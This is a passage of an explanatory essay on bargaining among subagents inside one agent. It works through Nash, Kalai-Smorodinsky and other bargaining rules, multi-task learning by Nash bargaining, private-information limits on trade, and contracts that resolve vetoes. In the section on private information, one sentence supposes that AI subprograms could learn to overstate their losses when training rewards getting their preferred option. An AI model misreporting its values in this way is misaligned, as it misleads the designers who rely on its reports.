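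But the outcome of their rule can depend on options Marta would never have taken. In the quarter-circle example with staying worth (6, 0), neither rule would choose a place worth more than 6 to the family subagent. If all such places are removed, Nash's solution stays at (8.73, 4.88), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (8.96, 4.44), because the family subagent's best case falls from 8 to 6.

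### Why a better fallback makes a subagent stubborn

Nash's conditions describe the final agreement but not how the bargainers reach it. In 1930, the economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that at each stage the party less willing to risk a breakdown concedes. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits Harsanyi with restating this theory in modern utility terms and showing that it leads to the same settlement as Nash's conditions.

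The theory measures each party's stubbornness by its risk limit. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, define it as

r = 1 − c/p,

where p is the party's gain over its fallback if it gets what it demands, and c is its gain if it accepts the other side's offer. If it holds out and the chance of breakdown is r, its expected gain is (1 − r) × p, which equals c exactly when r is the risk limit. It would rather accept the offer than face a higher risk.

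Suppose the career subagent demands (9, 4.36) and the family subagent demands (7, 7.14). When staying is worth (0, 0), the career subagent's risk limit is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent, and the family subagent's is 1 − 4.36/7.14, or 39 per cent. The career subagent has the lower limit, so it has to concede. If the career subagent's fallback rises to 6, its own demand is worth a gain of 3 and the family subagent's offer a gain of 1, so its risk limit becomes 1 − 1/3, or 67 per cent. The family subagent's limit is still 39 per cent, so it concedes instead. The higher fallback reduces both of the career subagent's gains by the same amount, which makes the gain from the offer a smaller fraction of the gain from its own demand.

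The family subagent might next demand (8, 6). The risk limits are then 33 per cent for the career subagent and 27 per cent for the family subagent, so the family subagent must concede again. If it lowers its demand to (8.5, 5.27), the limits are about 16.7 per cent for the career subagent and 17.3 per cent for the family subagent, so the career subagent must concede next. With small enough concessions, the two demands meet near (8.73, 4.88).

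This happens because the subagent with the lower risk limit always makes the proposal with the smaller product of gains. If the career subagent demands a gain of p₁ and offers the family subagent c₂, and the family subagent demands p₂ and offers the career subagent c₁, then 1 − c₁/p₁ is smaller than 1 − c₂/p₂ exactly when p₁ × c₂ is smaller than c₁ × p₂. To no longer have the lower risk limit, a subagent has to make a proposal with a larger product, and no proposal has a larger product than Nash's solution.

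Economists have doubted that bargainers behave like this. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that the theory works over several rounds only if both parties "almost perversely" ignore the concessions they have already seen and compare holding out only with giving in completely. The career subagent in the example has just seen its opponent concede twice and could reasonably wait for a third concession. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, showed that the theory's conclusions can change dramatically if the parties differ even slightly about how bad a breakdown would be. Subagents in one head presumably share most of their information, so such differences may be less of a problem for them than for two firms.

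Other models reach similar results without a series of concessions. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses once how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk of breakdown. Similar players split the gains equally, and a more risk-averse player gets less.

Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn describe a procedure in which both players make claims, and then each names the chance of breakdown it would impose if the other insisted on its claim. The player who names the lower chance proposes a compromise. The procedure leads to Nash's solution if the players can't revise their claims, and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. When staying is worth 6 to one of Marta's subagents and 0 to the other, and they can revise freely, they claim their best cases of 10 and 8, each name a 36 per cent chance of breakdown, and settle on a compromise that gives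 each 64 per cent of its largest possible gain over staying.

### The theorem behind the weighted sum

The fallback influences every step in Harsanyi's account of concessions, but it plays no part in his theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem uses the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. As Mongin (1994) states it, suppose every member of a group satisfies these axioms, the group as a whole does too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

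A coin toss shows why the theorem holds. Suppose one town gives Marta's subagents (5, 5), and a coin toss between the capital and the village gives them (10, 0) or (0, 10). Both subagents are indifferent between the town and the toss, provided they agree on the odds, so Marta must be indifferent too. Since she values the toss at its expected utility, her utility for the town must be halfway between her utilities for the capital and the village. The same reasoning applies to any odds, and only a weighted sum fits all these cases.

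A unanimity committee is exempt because it leaves some options unranked, whereas the theorem assumes that the group can rank everything.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They could even be negative unless the group also prefers an option that is better for one member and worse for none. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) choose the weights by rescaling each member's utility so that the member's worst available option is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. They then add the rescaled utilities. They apply this to a single person, treating her self in each period as a separate individual.

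Suppose a person has 100 units of money to spend over two years, and her enjoyment in each year is the square root of what she spends. Her first-year self cares equally about both years, while her second-year self cares only about the second. The first-year self would spend 50 units in each year. Peitler and Schlag's rule would have her spend about 15 in the first year and 85 in the second, because both selves benefit from second-year spending. This result depends on their assumption that people are indifferent to their own past consumption, and they leave open whether that is plausible.

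Once the weights are fixed, the status quo no longer matters. Suppose Marta's only alternatives to the town are the capital, the village and lotteries between them, so the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and staying is worth (4, 4). Nash's solution is (5, 5), a coin toss between the capital and the village. With weights of 0.6 for career and 0.4 for family, the weighted sum is 6 for the capital, 5 for the coin toss, and 4 for both the village and the town. Marta therefore moves to the capital, and the family subagent's utility falls from 4 to 0. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would also send her to the capital. If the weights are equal, every point on the line has the same weighted sum.

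Keeping the vetoes would prevent this. If Marta maximises the same weighted sum over only the options that give each subagent at least 4, she chooses a lottery worth (6, 4). The family subagent is no worse off than in the town, but all the gain goes to the career subagent. Masatlioglu and Ok's agent with several criteria works much like this. In such a model, the fallback limits the choice but doesn't affect how the subagents share the gains within those limits.

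### Does the whole agent still maximise expected utility?

Under Nash's rule, each subagent maximises expected utility, but the agent they form does not, because it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The axiom requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery between A and a third option C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C. This axiom is unrelated to Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

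Suppose staying is worth (0, 0), and Marta can choose the capital, the village or any lottery between them. The product of the gains is 0 in either place. The coin toss gives each subagent an expected gain of 5, for a product of 25, so Nash's rule ranks the toss above both places. But the toss differs from going to the capital for certain only in that Marta goes to the village on tails. By the independence axiom, if she prefers the toss to the capital, she must prefer the village to the capital. By the same reasoning, if she prefers the toss to the village, she must prefer the capital to the village, so ranking the toss above both places violates the axiom.

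Peitler and Schlag use this argument to show that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is consistent with their rationality condition. The condition requires that, for every menu of options and every combination of individual preferences, the group's ranking of the lotteries over that menu satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A solution is consistent with such a ranking if it always selects exactly the highest-ranked lotteries. The argument applies to any solution that is efficient and treats bargainers in matching positions equally. Peitler and Schlag call the result well known and cite versions of it going back to 1965.

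The conflict arises because Nash's rule multiplies expected gains. One could instead multiply the gains in each final outcome and then take the average, which would satisfy the independence axiom. But the coin toss would then score 0, because one subagent gains nothing whichever way the coin lands. A dull town worth (1, 1) would score 1, so Marta would choose it even though both subagents prefer the toss. Harsanyi's theorem implies that some such problem is unavoidable, because an agent that satisfies the axioms but doesn't maximise a weighted sum must sometimes prefer one option to another when all its subagents are indifferent between them.

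A single decision usually won't reveal the violation, because the point the agent picks also maximises some weighted sum. The violation becomes visible when the agent strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, or when its weights change with the fallback.

Preferring the toss would make sense between two people, because giving each a chance is a natural way to be fair. It is less obvious that Marta owes her career and her parents' welfare this sort of fairness. Also, if the coin sends her to the capital, the product of the gains is back to 0, so under the rule she would toss again unless she had committed herself to the result. Peitler and Schlag argue that since the theory assumes the individuals are rational, a good rule should make the group rational too. That seems right for an arbitrator who has to justify a ranking, but it doesn't show that real bargainers will reach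 an agreement that fits one.

For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag propose applying their rescaled sum only to options that everyone would accept. Each subagent's fallback then counts as 0 and its best outcome among those options as 1. When staying is worth (6, 0), the largest possible gains are 4 and 8, so a unit of career utility counts twice as much as a unit of family utility, and Marta ends up at about (8.94, 4.47). The status quo still affects the weights, but through the largest gains the subagents could make, not the gains they do make. The table compares the rules on the quarter circle, and its last column repeats the case without the places worth more than 6 to the family subagent.

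| Rule | Staying worth (0, 0) | Staying worth (6, 0) | Staying worth (6, 0), family utility capped at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (7.07, 7.07) | (8.73, 4.88) | (8.73, 4.88) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7.07, 7.07) | (8.57, 5.15) | (8.96, 4.44) |
| Peitler and Schlag | (7.07, 7.07) | (8.94, 4.47) | (8.32, 5.55) |
| Sum with fixed equal weights | (7.07, 7.07) | (7.07, 7.07) | (8.00, 6.00) |

If the family subagent loses its best options, it does worse under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule but better under Peitler and Schlag's rule, which gives a subagent more weight when its best available outcome is worse. An agent that follows Peitler and Schlag's rule maximises expected utility within each menu, but the weights on its subagents can change from one menu to the next.

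On the straight frontier with staying worth (4, 4), their rule ranks all the acceptable points from (6, 4) to (4, 6) equally. Any rule that satisfies their rationality condition and weights the two subagents equally must do the same. If Marta strictly prefers the compromise at (5, 5) to the other points on that line, she is not maximising expected utility.

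## When bargaining leaves the agent where it is

The bargaining rules of Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Peitler and Schlag all choose among changes that every subagent would accept. If there are none, the agent stays where it is under all of these rules. It wastes nothing by staying, because every move would make some subagent worse off. Staying is wasteful when the agent misses a Pareto improvement. This can happen because subagents hide what they know, because finding a deal takes too much effort, or because one subagent can't compensate another.

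An observer who sees only that Marta stays in the town can't tell whether she is missing a better option. A friend could test this by suggesting places. If she moves to the halfway city after the friend mentions it, an improvement existed all along. If she turns down every suggestion, there may have been none.

### When every move hurts a subagent

Suppose Marta's possible homes again lie on the quarter circle, and the town where she lives is one of them, worth 6 to her career subagent and 8 to her family subagent. Since 6² + 8² = 100, the town is on the Pareto frontier. Anywhere nearer the capital is worse for the family subagent, and anywhere nearer the village is worse for the career subagent, so whichever subagent would lose from a move vetoes it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select (6, 8), the only feasible point that satisfies both participation constraints.

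An agent that weighted the two utilities equally and maximised their sum would move to (7.07, 7.07), raising the sum from 14 to 14.14. Fixed weights would keep Marta in the town only if career and family were weighted 3 to 4.

The vetoes protect a lopsided starting point as firmly as a balanced one. If the town were worth (9.8, 1.99), the family subagent would gain more than 5 units from moving to (7.07, 7.07) and the career subagent would lose less than 3, but the career subagent would still refuse. The two scales are not comparable, so this doesn't prove that the move would be better overall. Even if Marta could compare them well, a unanimity committee would not use the comparison.

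If the town is slightly inside the frontier, Marta can move, but not far. From (6, 7.9), the career subagent can gain at most 0.13 and the family subagent at most 0.1. Her options are this limited only because the present state is also the fallback. If the fallback were (0, 0), she would move to (7.07, 7.07) under Nash's rule from anywhere on the arc.

### What lotteries change

Suppose staying is worth (1, 1) to the two subagents, and the only alternatives are worth (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each alternative leaves one subagent with nothing, so that subagent vetoes it. An even lottery between the alternatives gives each subagent an expected utility of 1.5, so both accept. They would also accept uneven odds if each had more than a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite.

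If the alternatives are worth only (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8), an even lottery gives each subagent 0.9, and both refuse. Changing the odds doesn't help, because each subagent would need at least a 56 per cent chance of its favourite, and two such chances add up to more than 100 per cent.

A valuable prize for one subagent can make up for a modest prize for the other. With alternatives worth (1.5, 0) and (0, 4), the career subagent needs at least a 67 per cent chance of its favourite, but the family subagent needs only a 25 per cent chance of its own. A lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the first alternative and a 30 per cent chance of the second is worth 1.05 to the career subagent and 1.2 to the family subagent, so both accept.

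Lotteries like these become harder to agree on as the number of subagents grows. Suppose staying is worth 1 to each of ten subagents, and each has a favourite alternative that is worth nothing to the other nine. An even lottery over the favourites gives each subagent a tenth of its favourite's value, so all ten prefer the lottery to staying only if each values its favourite at more than 10.

On the quarter circle, lotteries don't help, because for any lottery between two places on the arc, there is another place on the arc that both subagents prefer. Lotteries also don't help the pizza agent when it has mushroom and its only alternative is pepperoni, because any chance of pepperoni lowers the mushroom subagent's expected utility. Where a lottery does help, the agent must also be able to commit to the result, as with Marta's coin toss.

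### Do more subagents mean more inertia?

If each of n subagents has an independent 50 per cent chance of approving a proposal, the probability that they all approve is 2^−n. For ten subagents, this is 1 in 1,024. The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent assumption. If each subagent had a 90 per cent chance of approving, all ten would approve 35 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the agent considers only one proposal, when it could look for one that suits every subagent. Suppose Marta can make small changes to her working hours, her spending and how often she visits her parents. Each combination of changes is a step in a three-dimensional space. For small steps, each subagent has a favourite direction and gains from any step less than 90 degrees from it. So the agent can make every subagent better off if some step is less than 90 degrees from all their favourite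 directions.

The chance of this for random directions follows from a theorem in Wendel (1962), *A Problem in Geometric Probability*. For n subagents and D dimensions, it is

P = [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, D−1)] / 2^(n−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give two conditions for it. Reversing any of the directions must leave their joint probability distribution unchanged, and any D of the directions must be linearly independent with probability 1, which excludes cases such as three directions in the same plane when D is 3. The directions need not be independent of one another in the statistical sense.

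With ten subagents and three dimensions, the sum is 1 + 9 + 36 = 46. Dividing by 2⁹ = 512 gives about 9 per cent.

The formula follows from counting regions of space. Each subagent has a plane through Marta's current state, at right angles to its favourite direction. The subagent gains from steps on one side of the plane and loses from steps on the other. Ten planes cut the space into 92 regions, and all steps within a region have the same supporters. Reversing a subagent's favourite direction swaps the two sides of its plane but doesn't move the plane. With the planes fixed, there are 1,024 ways to choose the good side of every plane, and the symmetry condition makes them equally likely. Each region has unanimous support under exactly one of them. So some region has unanimous support in 92 cases out of 1,024, which is the same 9 per cent.

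P is also the chance that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most D − 1 heads, according to *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021). If n is at most D, there are too few tosses to give more heads than that, so a common improvement is certain. *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026) states the theorem in a form that covers this case. If n is twice D, P is exactly one half.

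| Subagents | All approve one random proposal | Some step helps all, D = 1 | Some step helps all, D = 3 | Some step helps all, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.04% | 50% |

More subagents mean more inertia if the number of dimensions stays the same, but additional dimensions can offset this. When the number of dimensions D is large, the change from almost certain improvement to almost certain inertia is abrupt. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) places the change around n = 2D, where n is the number of subagents, in a window whose width relative to D shrinks like 1/√D. With 100 dimensions, 150 subagents can almost always find a common improvement, but 300 almost never can.

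Real interests are unlikely to be symmetric, and this often makes a common improvement more likely. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, cite a result by Wagner and Welzl that Wendel's figure is the lowest possible chance of a common improvement when the directions are independent and share one continuous distribution. Any shared leaning among such subagents can therefore only raise the chance. But Hayakawa and colleagues also show that if the directions average out to zero, each subagent beyond the first D + 1 lowers the chance, which approaches zero as the number of subagents grows. These results don't cover subagents whose aims are opposed by nature. Two subagents that want exactly opposite things can't agree on any step, however many dimensions there are.

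The theorem also treats the agent's current state as accidental. An agent that has been bargaining for years will already have made most of the changes that suit all its subagents, so their remaining interests will tend to conflict.

### Training a neural network by consent

Multi-task learning, a kind of machine learning, provides an example of an agent running out of changes that benefit all its subagents. Engineers train one neural network to do several tasks, such as detecting lanes and other objects for a self-driving car. Each task has a loss, a number that falls as the network gets better at it. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, and a step that helps one task may harm another.

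Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each step as a bargain between the tasks. In their method, Nash-MTL, a task's utility is the rate at which the step reduces its loss. If the tasks don't agree, the parameters stay as they are. Let gᵢ be the direction that reduces task i's loss fastest, with a length equal to the rate of reduction. The step that maximises the product of the gains is then, up to scale,

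α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₙgₙ, where αᵢ = 1 / (task i's gain from the step).

Marta's weights at Nash's solution had the same form, one divided by the gain.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, the first task's direction is (10, 0), and the second's is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding them gives (9.4, 0.8), which helps the first task but makes the second worse, because the first direction is much longer. For two tasks, Nash-MTL amounts to scaling both directions to length 1 before adding them. The step is then (0.4, 0.8), which helps both tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that weighted losses in language model training may likewise fail to find steps that improve every objective.

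A network usually has far more parameters than tasks, so if the tasks' directions were random, Wendel's theorem would guarantee a step that helps every task. But training keeps taking such steps until none is left. It has then reached a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the tasks' directions, with no negative weights, is zero. Navon and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the losses and step sizes, the losses converge to their values at such a point. If the losses are also convex, so that any local minimum is a global one, that point is Pareto optimal.

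In its developers' tests on ten tasks for a simulated robot, a shared network trained with Nash-MTL succeeded 91 per cent of the time, about as often as ten separately trained networks (90 per cent) and far more often than a shared network with ordinary training (49 per cent). Nash-MTL didn't remove every conflict. When one network was trained to predict eleven properties of molecules, its results were on average 62 per cent worse than those of separate networks with Nash-MTL, and 178 per cent worse when the losses were simply added.

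Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* that training ends at a stationary point if each step is a weighted average of the tasks' directions and harms no task, so Nash's product is not the reason it ends there. Giving the tasks unequal bargaining power, as in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023), changes the direction of each step but doesn't avoid such points, because every task still has to gain from the step.

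Changing the fallback, however, can let the agent move. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first lets the tasks compete until they reach an equilibrium, then uses their losses at that equilibrium as the disagreement point for the rest of training. A task's loss can then rise from one step to the next, as long as it stays below its equilibrium level. The network can therefore move along the frontier, as Marta could if her fallback were (0, 0) instead of her present home.

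*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) extends these methods to language models with a version of Nash-MTL that runs on top of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that training by strict consent can stop too early. A network may be at a point where no small step helps every objective, although a distant point is better for all of them. Reaching that point requires letting one objective get worse temporarily. They call the place where the network stops a "risk-averse equilibrium". This inertia is wasteful because training that considers only small steps misses the better point.

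Tan and colleagues weaken the veto by reducing an objective's weight when a change would harm it but benefit the others on balance. With the method's temperature set to 1, a surplus of 2 for the others cuts that weight to about 24 per cent. They tested the method by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be helpful and harmless. Another language model gave it average scores of 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for the method in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which looks for steps that help both objectives. The higher scores suggest that the stricter method missed some improvements. However, scores varied by about two points between test items, much more than the difference between the methods.

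The surplus doesn't reliably show whether a better point lies beyond the valley. At (6, 8) on Marta's quarter circle, the career subagent could also gain a good deal if the family subagent's objection counted for less, but no point on the arc is better for both. The definition of the method's end point doesn't require each objective to finish above where it started, so an objective that falls along the way may never recover.

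### Deals missed because of private information

People who bargain can exaggerate their losses, which isn't possible in Nash-MTL because it takes each task's direction directly from the network. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983), a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the probabilities of the other's possible values. Each must expect not to lose by taking part, whatever their own value, and nobody else contributes money.

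If the buyer's and seller's values are independent and vary continuously over overlapping ranges, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more. To prove this, it's enough to study procedures in which both parties report their values honestly, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game can be reproduced by such a procedure. A mediator could ask both parties for their values and then make the moves they would have made themselves. Neither would gain by lying, because a lie would only lead the mediator to make moves that the party could have made in the original game but had no reason to.

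Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer and the seller each name a price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. A seller who asks for a bit more than the object is worth to her gets a better price when a trade happens, and loses only trades that would have brought her little. The buyer has a similar reason to offer less. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from Chatterjee and Samuelson, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

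In this equilibrium, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's on the 0-to-1 scale, and no other procedure that meets the conditions gives a larger expected total gain. They miss about 44 per cent of the trades that would help both of them. These are the least valuable trades, so they lose only about 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen by paying an average of 1/6 per negotiation. For example, the buyer could pay the seller's reported value and the seller could receive the buyer's reported value. Neither could gain by lying, since neither's report would affect their own price. But the seller would receive more than the buyer paid, and the outsider would cover the difference. Trades are worthwhile half the time, and the difference then averages 1/3, so the outsider would pay 1/6 on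 average across all negotiations.

A right to keep the status quo is part of the reason trade can be inefficient. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that were efficient without a subsidy, but under them some people could expect to end up worse off than if no trade took place. Efficient trade is also possible when the values are not continuous. If the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, they can trade at a price of 2 whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to a person, and find that efficient trade is possible if people's utility functions don't respond too strongly to their private information.

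*Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews work showing that the losses from inefficient trade disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A unanimity committee doesn't share this advantage because it can't bypass a member with a veto, whereas a buyer in a large market can go to another seller when one holds out for too much.

Marta's subagents probably don't have private information in the required sense, which means that one knows something the other doesn't and gains by misrepresenting it. Marta may not know how much she would miss her parents, but if neither subagent knows, neither can exploit the other's ignorance. They would bargain over expected utilities and could still reach every deal that looked good to both. The theorem also assumes that the subagents' values are independent, which is unlikely because they share a past, and they have no money to pay each other.

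The theorem applies more naturally to an AI system made of separately trained programs that report how much each option is worth to them. A program could learn to overstate its losses if training rewards it for getting the option it prefers. A designer who can inspect the programs could read the values directly, as Nash-MTL does with its tasks. Otherwise, fixed terms can limit the lost gains, because nobody has a reason to lie when no answer can change the terms. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fixed price of 0.5 that each side can only accept or refuse secures three-quarters of the possible gains.

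### The cost of looking for a deal

Subagents that hide nothing from one another may still stay put because searching for an improvement would lower their utility more than the improvement would raise it. Suppose ten subagents consider random proposals, and each independently approves a proposal with a probability of one half. On average, they will consider 1,024 proposals to find one that all ten approve. If considering a proposal lowers each subagent's utility by 0.01 units, each loses about 10 units in the search, which is more than either of Marta's subagents could gain from any move in her original table.

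This applies inside a single agent at least as much as between people, because thinking takes time. In tests of Nash-MTL on the simulated robot, an episode of training took 40.7 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for a shared network without bargaining. Navon and colleagues reduced this to 7.9 seconds by recalculating the weights only once every 100 steps, but success fell from 91 to 87 per cent. The network uses old weights during the other 99 steps, so these steps are not guaranteed to benefit every task.

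Whether this inertia is wasteful depends on whether we count the effort of finding a better option. Once that effort is subtracted from the gains, there may be no Pareto improvement left, and staying put is then the best the agent can do. Marta's friend already knows about the halfway city and can see that Marta would be happier there. To find that out herself, Marta would have to spend months of evenings looking into cities, most of which would be no good.

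### When one subagent can't pay another

Some changes would benefit every subagent only if the winners compensated the losers. In Marta's original table, the capital is worth (10, 0), so the family subagent vetoes it if the two vote only on where she lives. But suppose Marta would earn more in the capital, and could use part of her salary to pay a carer for her parents and part of her free time to visit them. If this lowers the career subagent's utility by 3 and raises the family subagent's by 5, the package is worth (7, 5). Both prefer that to the (4, 4) they get in the town.

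Subagents have no money of their own, but they share the agent's income and time, and shifting these from one aim to another can compensate a subagent as a payment would. If side payments between subagents are banned, the agent therefore judges options one at a time and never as packages. This wastes opportunities even if the subagents know everything about each other. If no transfer is possible, because Marta's parents refuse a carer and live too far away to visit, she wastes nothing by staying put, since no available option would serve one of her aims better without serving another worse.

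The timing can also prevent a deal, because the family subagent has to agree before Marta leaves, but the carer and the visits come afterwards. Once she has settled in the capital, the career subagent could block the spending, so the family subagent has good reason to refuse unless something binds Marta to the whole deal.

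## Contracts that would end the deadlock

A binding contract could get Marta to the capital. *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, applies the same idea to unanimity committees in general. In 2019, Wentworth had argued that such a committee wastes nothing, although no utility function describes it. He credits the AI researcher Nate Soares with convincing him that this was wrong. The committee in the 2019 argument could only accept or refuse trades as they came. Soares argued that if members can also make contracts about future trades, they will use those contracts to fill the gaps in the committee's preferences.

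### Two vetoes on one route

The two subagents are called John and David, after the authors, and they have to share a pizza.

| Utility to | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If the only route from mushroom to pepperoni goes through anchovy, they keep the mushroom pizza.

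Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then rank all five pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But the contract can leave David worse off if chances to make the second swap are much more common than chances to make the first, because he then mostly loses anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide, at signing, whether each waiver takes effect. They choose the two probabilities so that the expected amount of anchovy is the same as without a contract. The only expected change is then from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

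Their pair gets three offers, each to replace whatever pizza they have with a randomly chosen one. Suppose John and David start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. Their chances of ending up with each pizza are then as follows:

| Final pizza | No contract | Only John waives | Both waive | John waives, David waives with 78% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
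| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 22.4% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 22.4% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The randomised contract moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so each subagent's expected utility rises by 0.048. In this example both would gain even without randomising, but John would gain 0.080 and David 0.032. If John always waives, both benefit from any probability between 44 and 100 per cent that David waives. Choosing within that range is a bargaining problem like Marta's, and Nash's rule gives 94 per cent.

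The gain also depends on where they start. If they start with mushroom and get the same three offers, they already accept pepperoni whenever it comes, so switching to anchovy first can't help John. With both waivers, the chance of pepperoni stays at 29.6 per cent, while the chance of anchovy rises by 15.2 percentage points and the chance of mushroom falls by the same amount. John loses under every version of this contract in which he sometimes waives his veto. The general proof assumes that David's waiver can make anchovy less likely, which is impossible if they would never end up with anchovy without the contract.

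### Strong incompleteness

The argument applies to what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete preferences. An agent has them if it prefers some state B to some state A, and there is a third state C that it ranks against neither. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. They make two claims about agents that choose among finitely many states:

- If the preferences are strongly incomplete, the agent can complete them, perhaps at random, so that some probability moves from a worse state to a better one and none moves the other way.
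- If they are not strongly incomplete, a utility function already describes the agent.

To prove the first claim, they add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common. They set both to 1 and check whether C has become more or less common. Then they lower whichever probability is responsible until C returns to its original frequency. In the pizza example, anchovy fell from 16.8 to 15.2 per cent when both waived, so David's probability had to be lowered.

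The proof of the second claim sorts the states into groups, with no preferences between states in the same group. Suppose X is better than Y, and X′ is in the same group as X. If the agent couldn't rank X′ against Y, then X′ would be unranked against both X and Y, which is strong incompleteness, so the agent must rank them. It can't prefer Y to X′, because it would then also prefer X to X′, which are unranked. X′ is therefore better than Y. Repeating this step shows that everything in one group is better than everything in the other, so the groups can be numbered from worst to best and the numbers can serve as utilities.

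By this definition, the original committee with four pizzas was not strongly incomplete, because its only unranked pair was pepperoni and mushroom. Utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 2 describe its preferences if an agent may refuse to swap things of equal utility. Adding a fifth option, pepperoni with a penny, makes the committee strongly incomplete, because mushroom is now unranked against both the better and the worse version of pepperoni. Philosophers call this use of a small bonus a small improvement argument. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which this argument and two close relatives reveal incomplete preferences, and they conclude that the arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

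### What the contract takes for granted

John and David must agree on which offers are likely. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and they will get just one offer, either anchovy or pepperoni. When either one's waiver takes effect, he loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both offers are possible and John and David agree on the odds, some pair of waiver probabilities benefits them both. But suppose John thinks an anchovy offer is four times as likely as a pepperoni offer, and David thinks the reverse. John will sign only if David's waiver probability is more than twice his own, while David will sign only if it is less than half of John's. No probabilities satisfy both, although bets on the offers might make a deal possible.

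The contract also has to bind them. Once they have anchovy, David would gain by vetoing the swap to pepperoni, and if John expects this, he won't give up mushroom. The random draw can also make John want to cancel the contract before the first pizza arrives. In the example with three offers, there is a 22 per cent chance that David keeps his veto while John loses his, which leaves John worse off than he would have been without a contract. No court can enforce a contract between subagents, so the agent needs another way to bind itself. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process could set the preferences before any trading begins.

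Even if the subagents can make binding contracts, they might fail to agree on one. Wentworth and Lorell concede that a breakdown in bargaining could leave the agent with worse preferences than it could have had. A commenter cited Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, under which private information can block deals that would help both sides. This is less of a worry for John and David, because they know each other's tastes.

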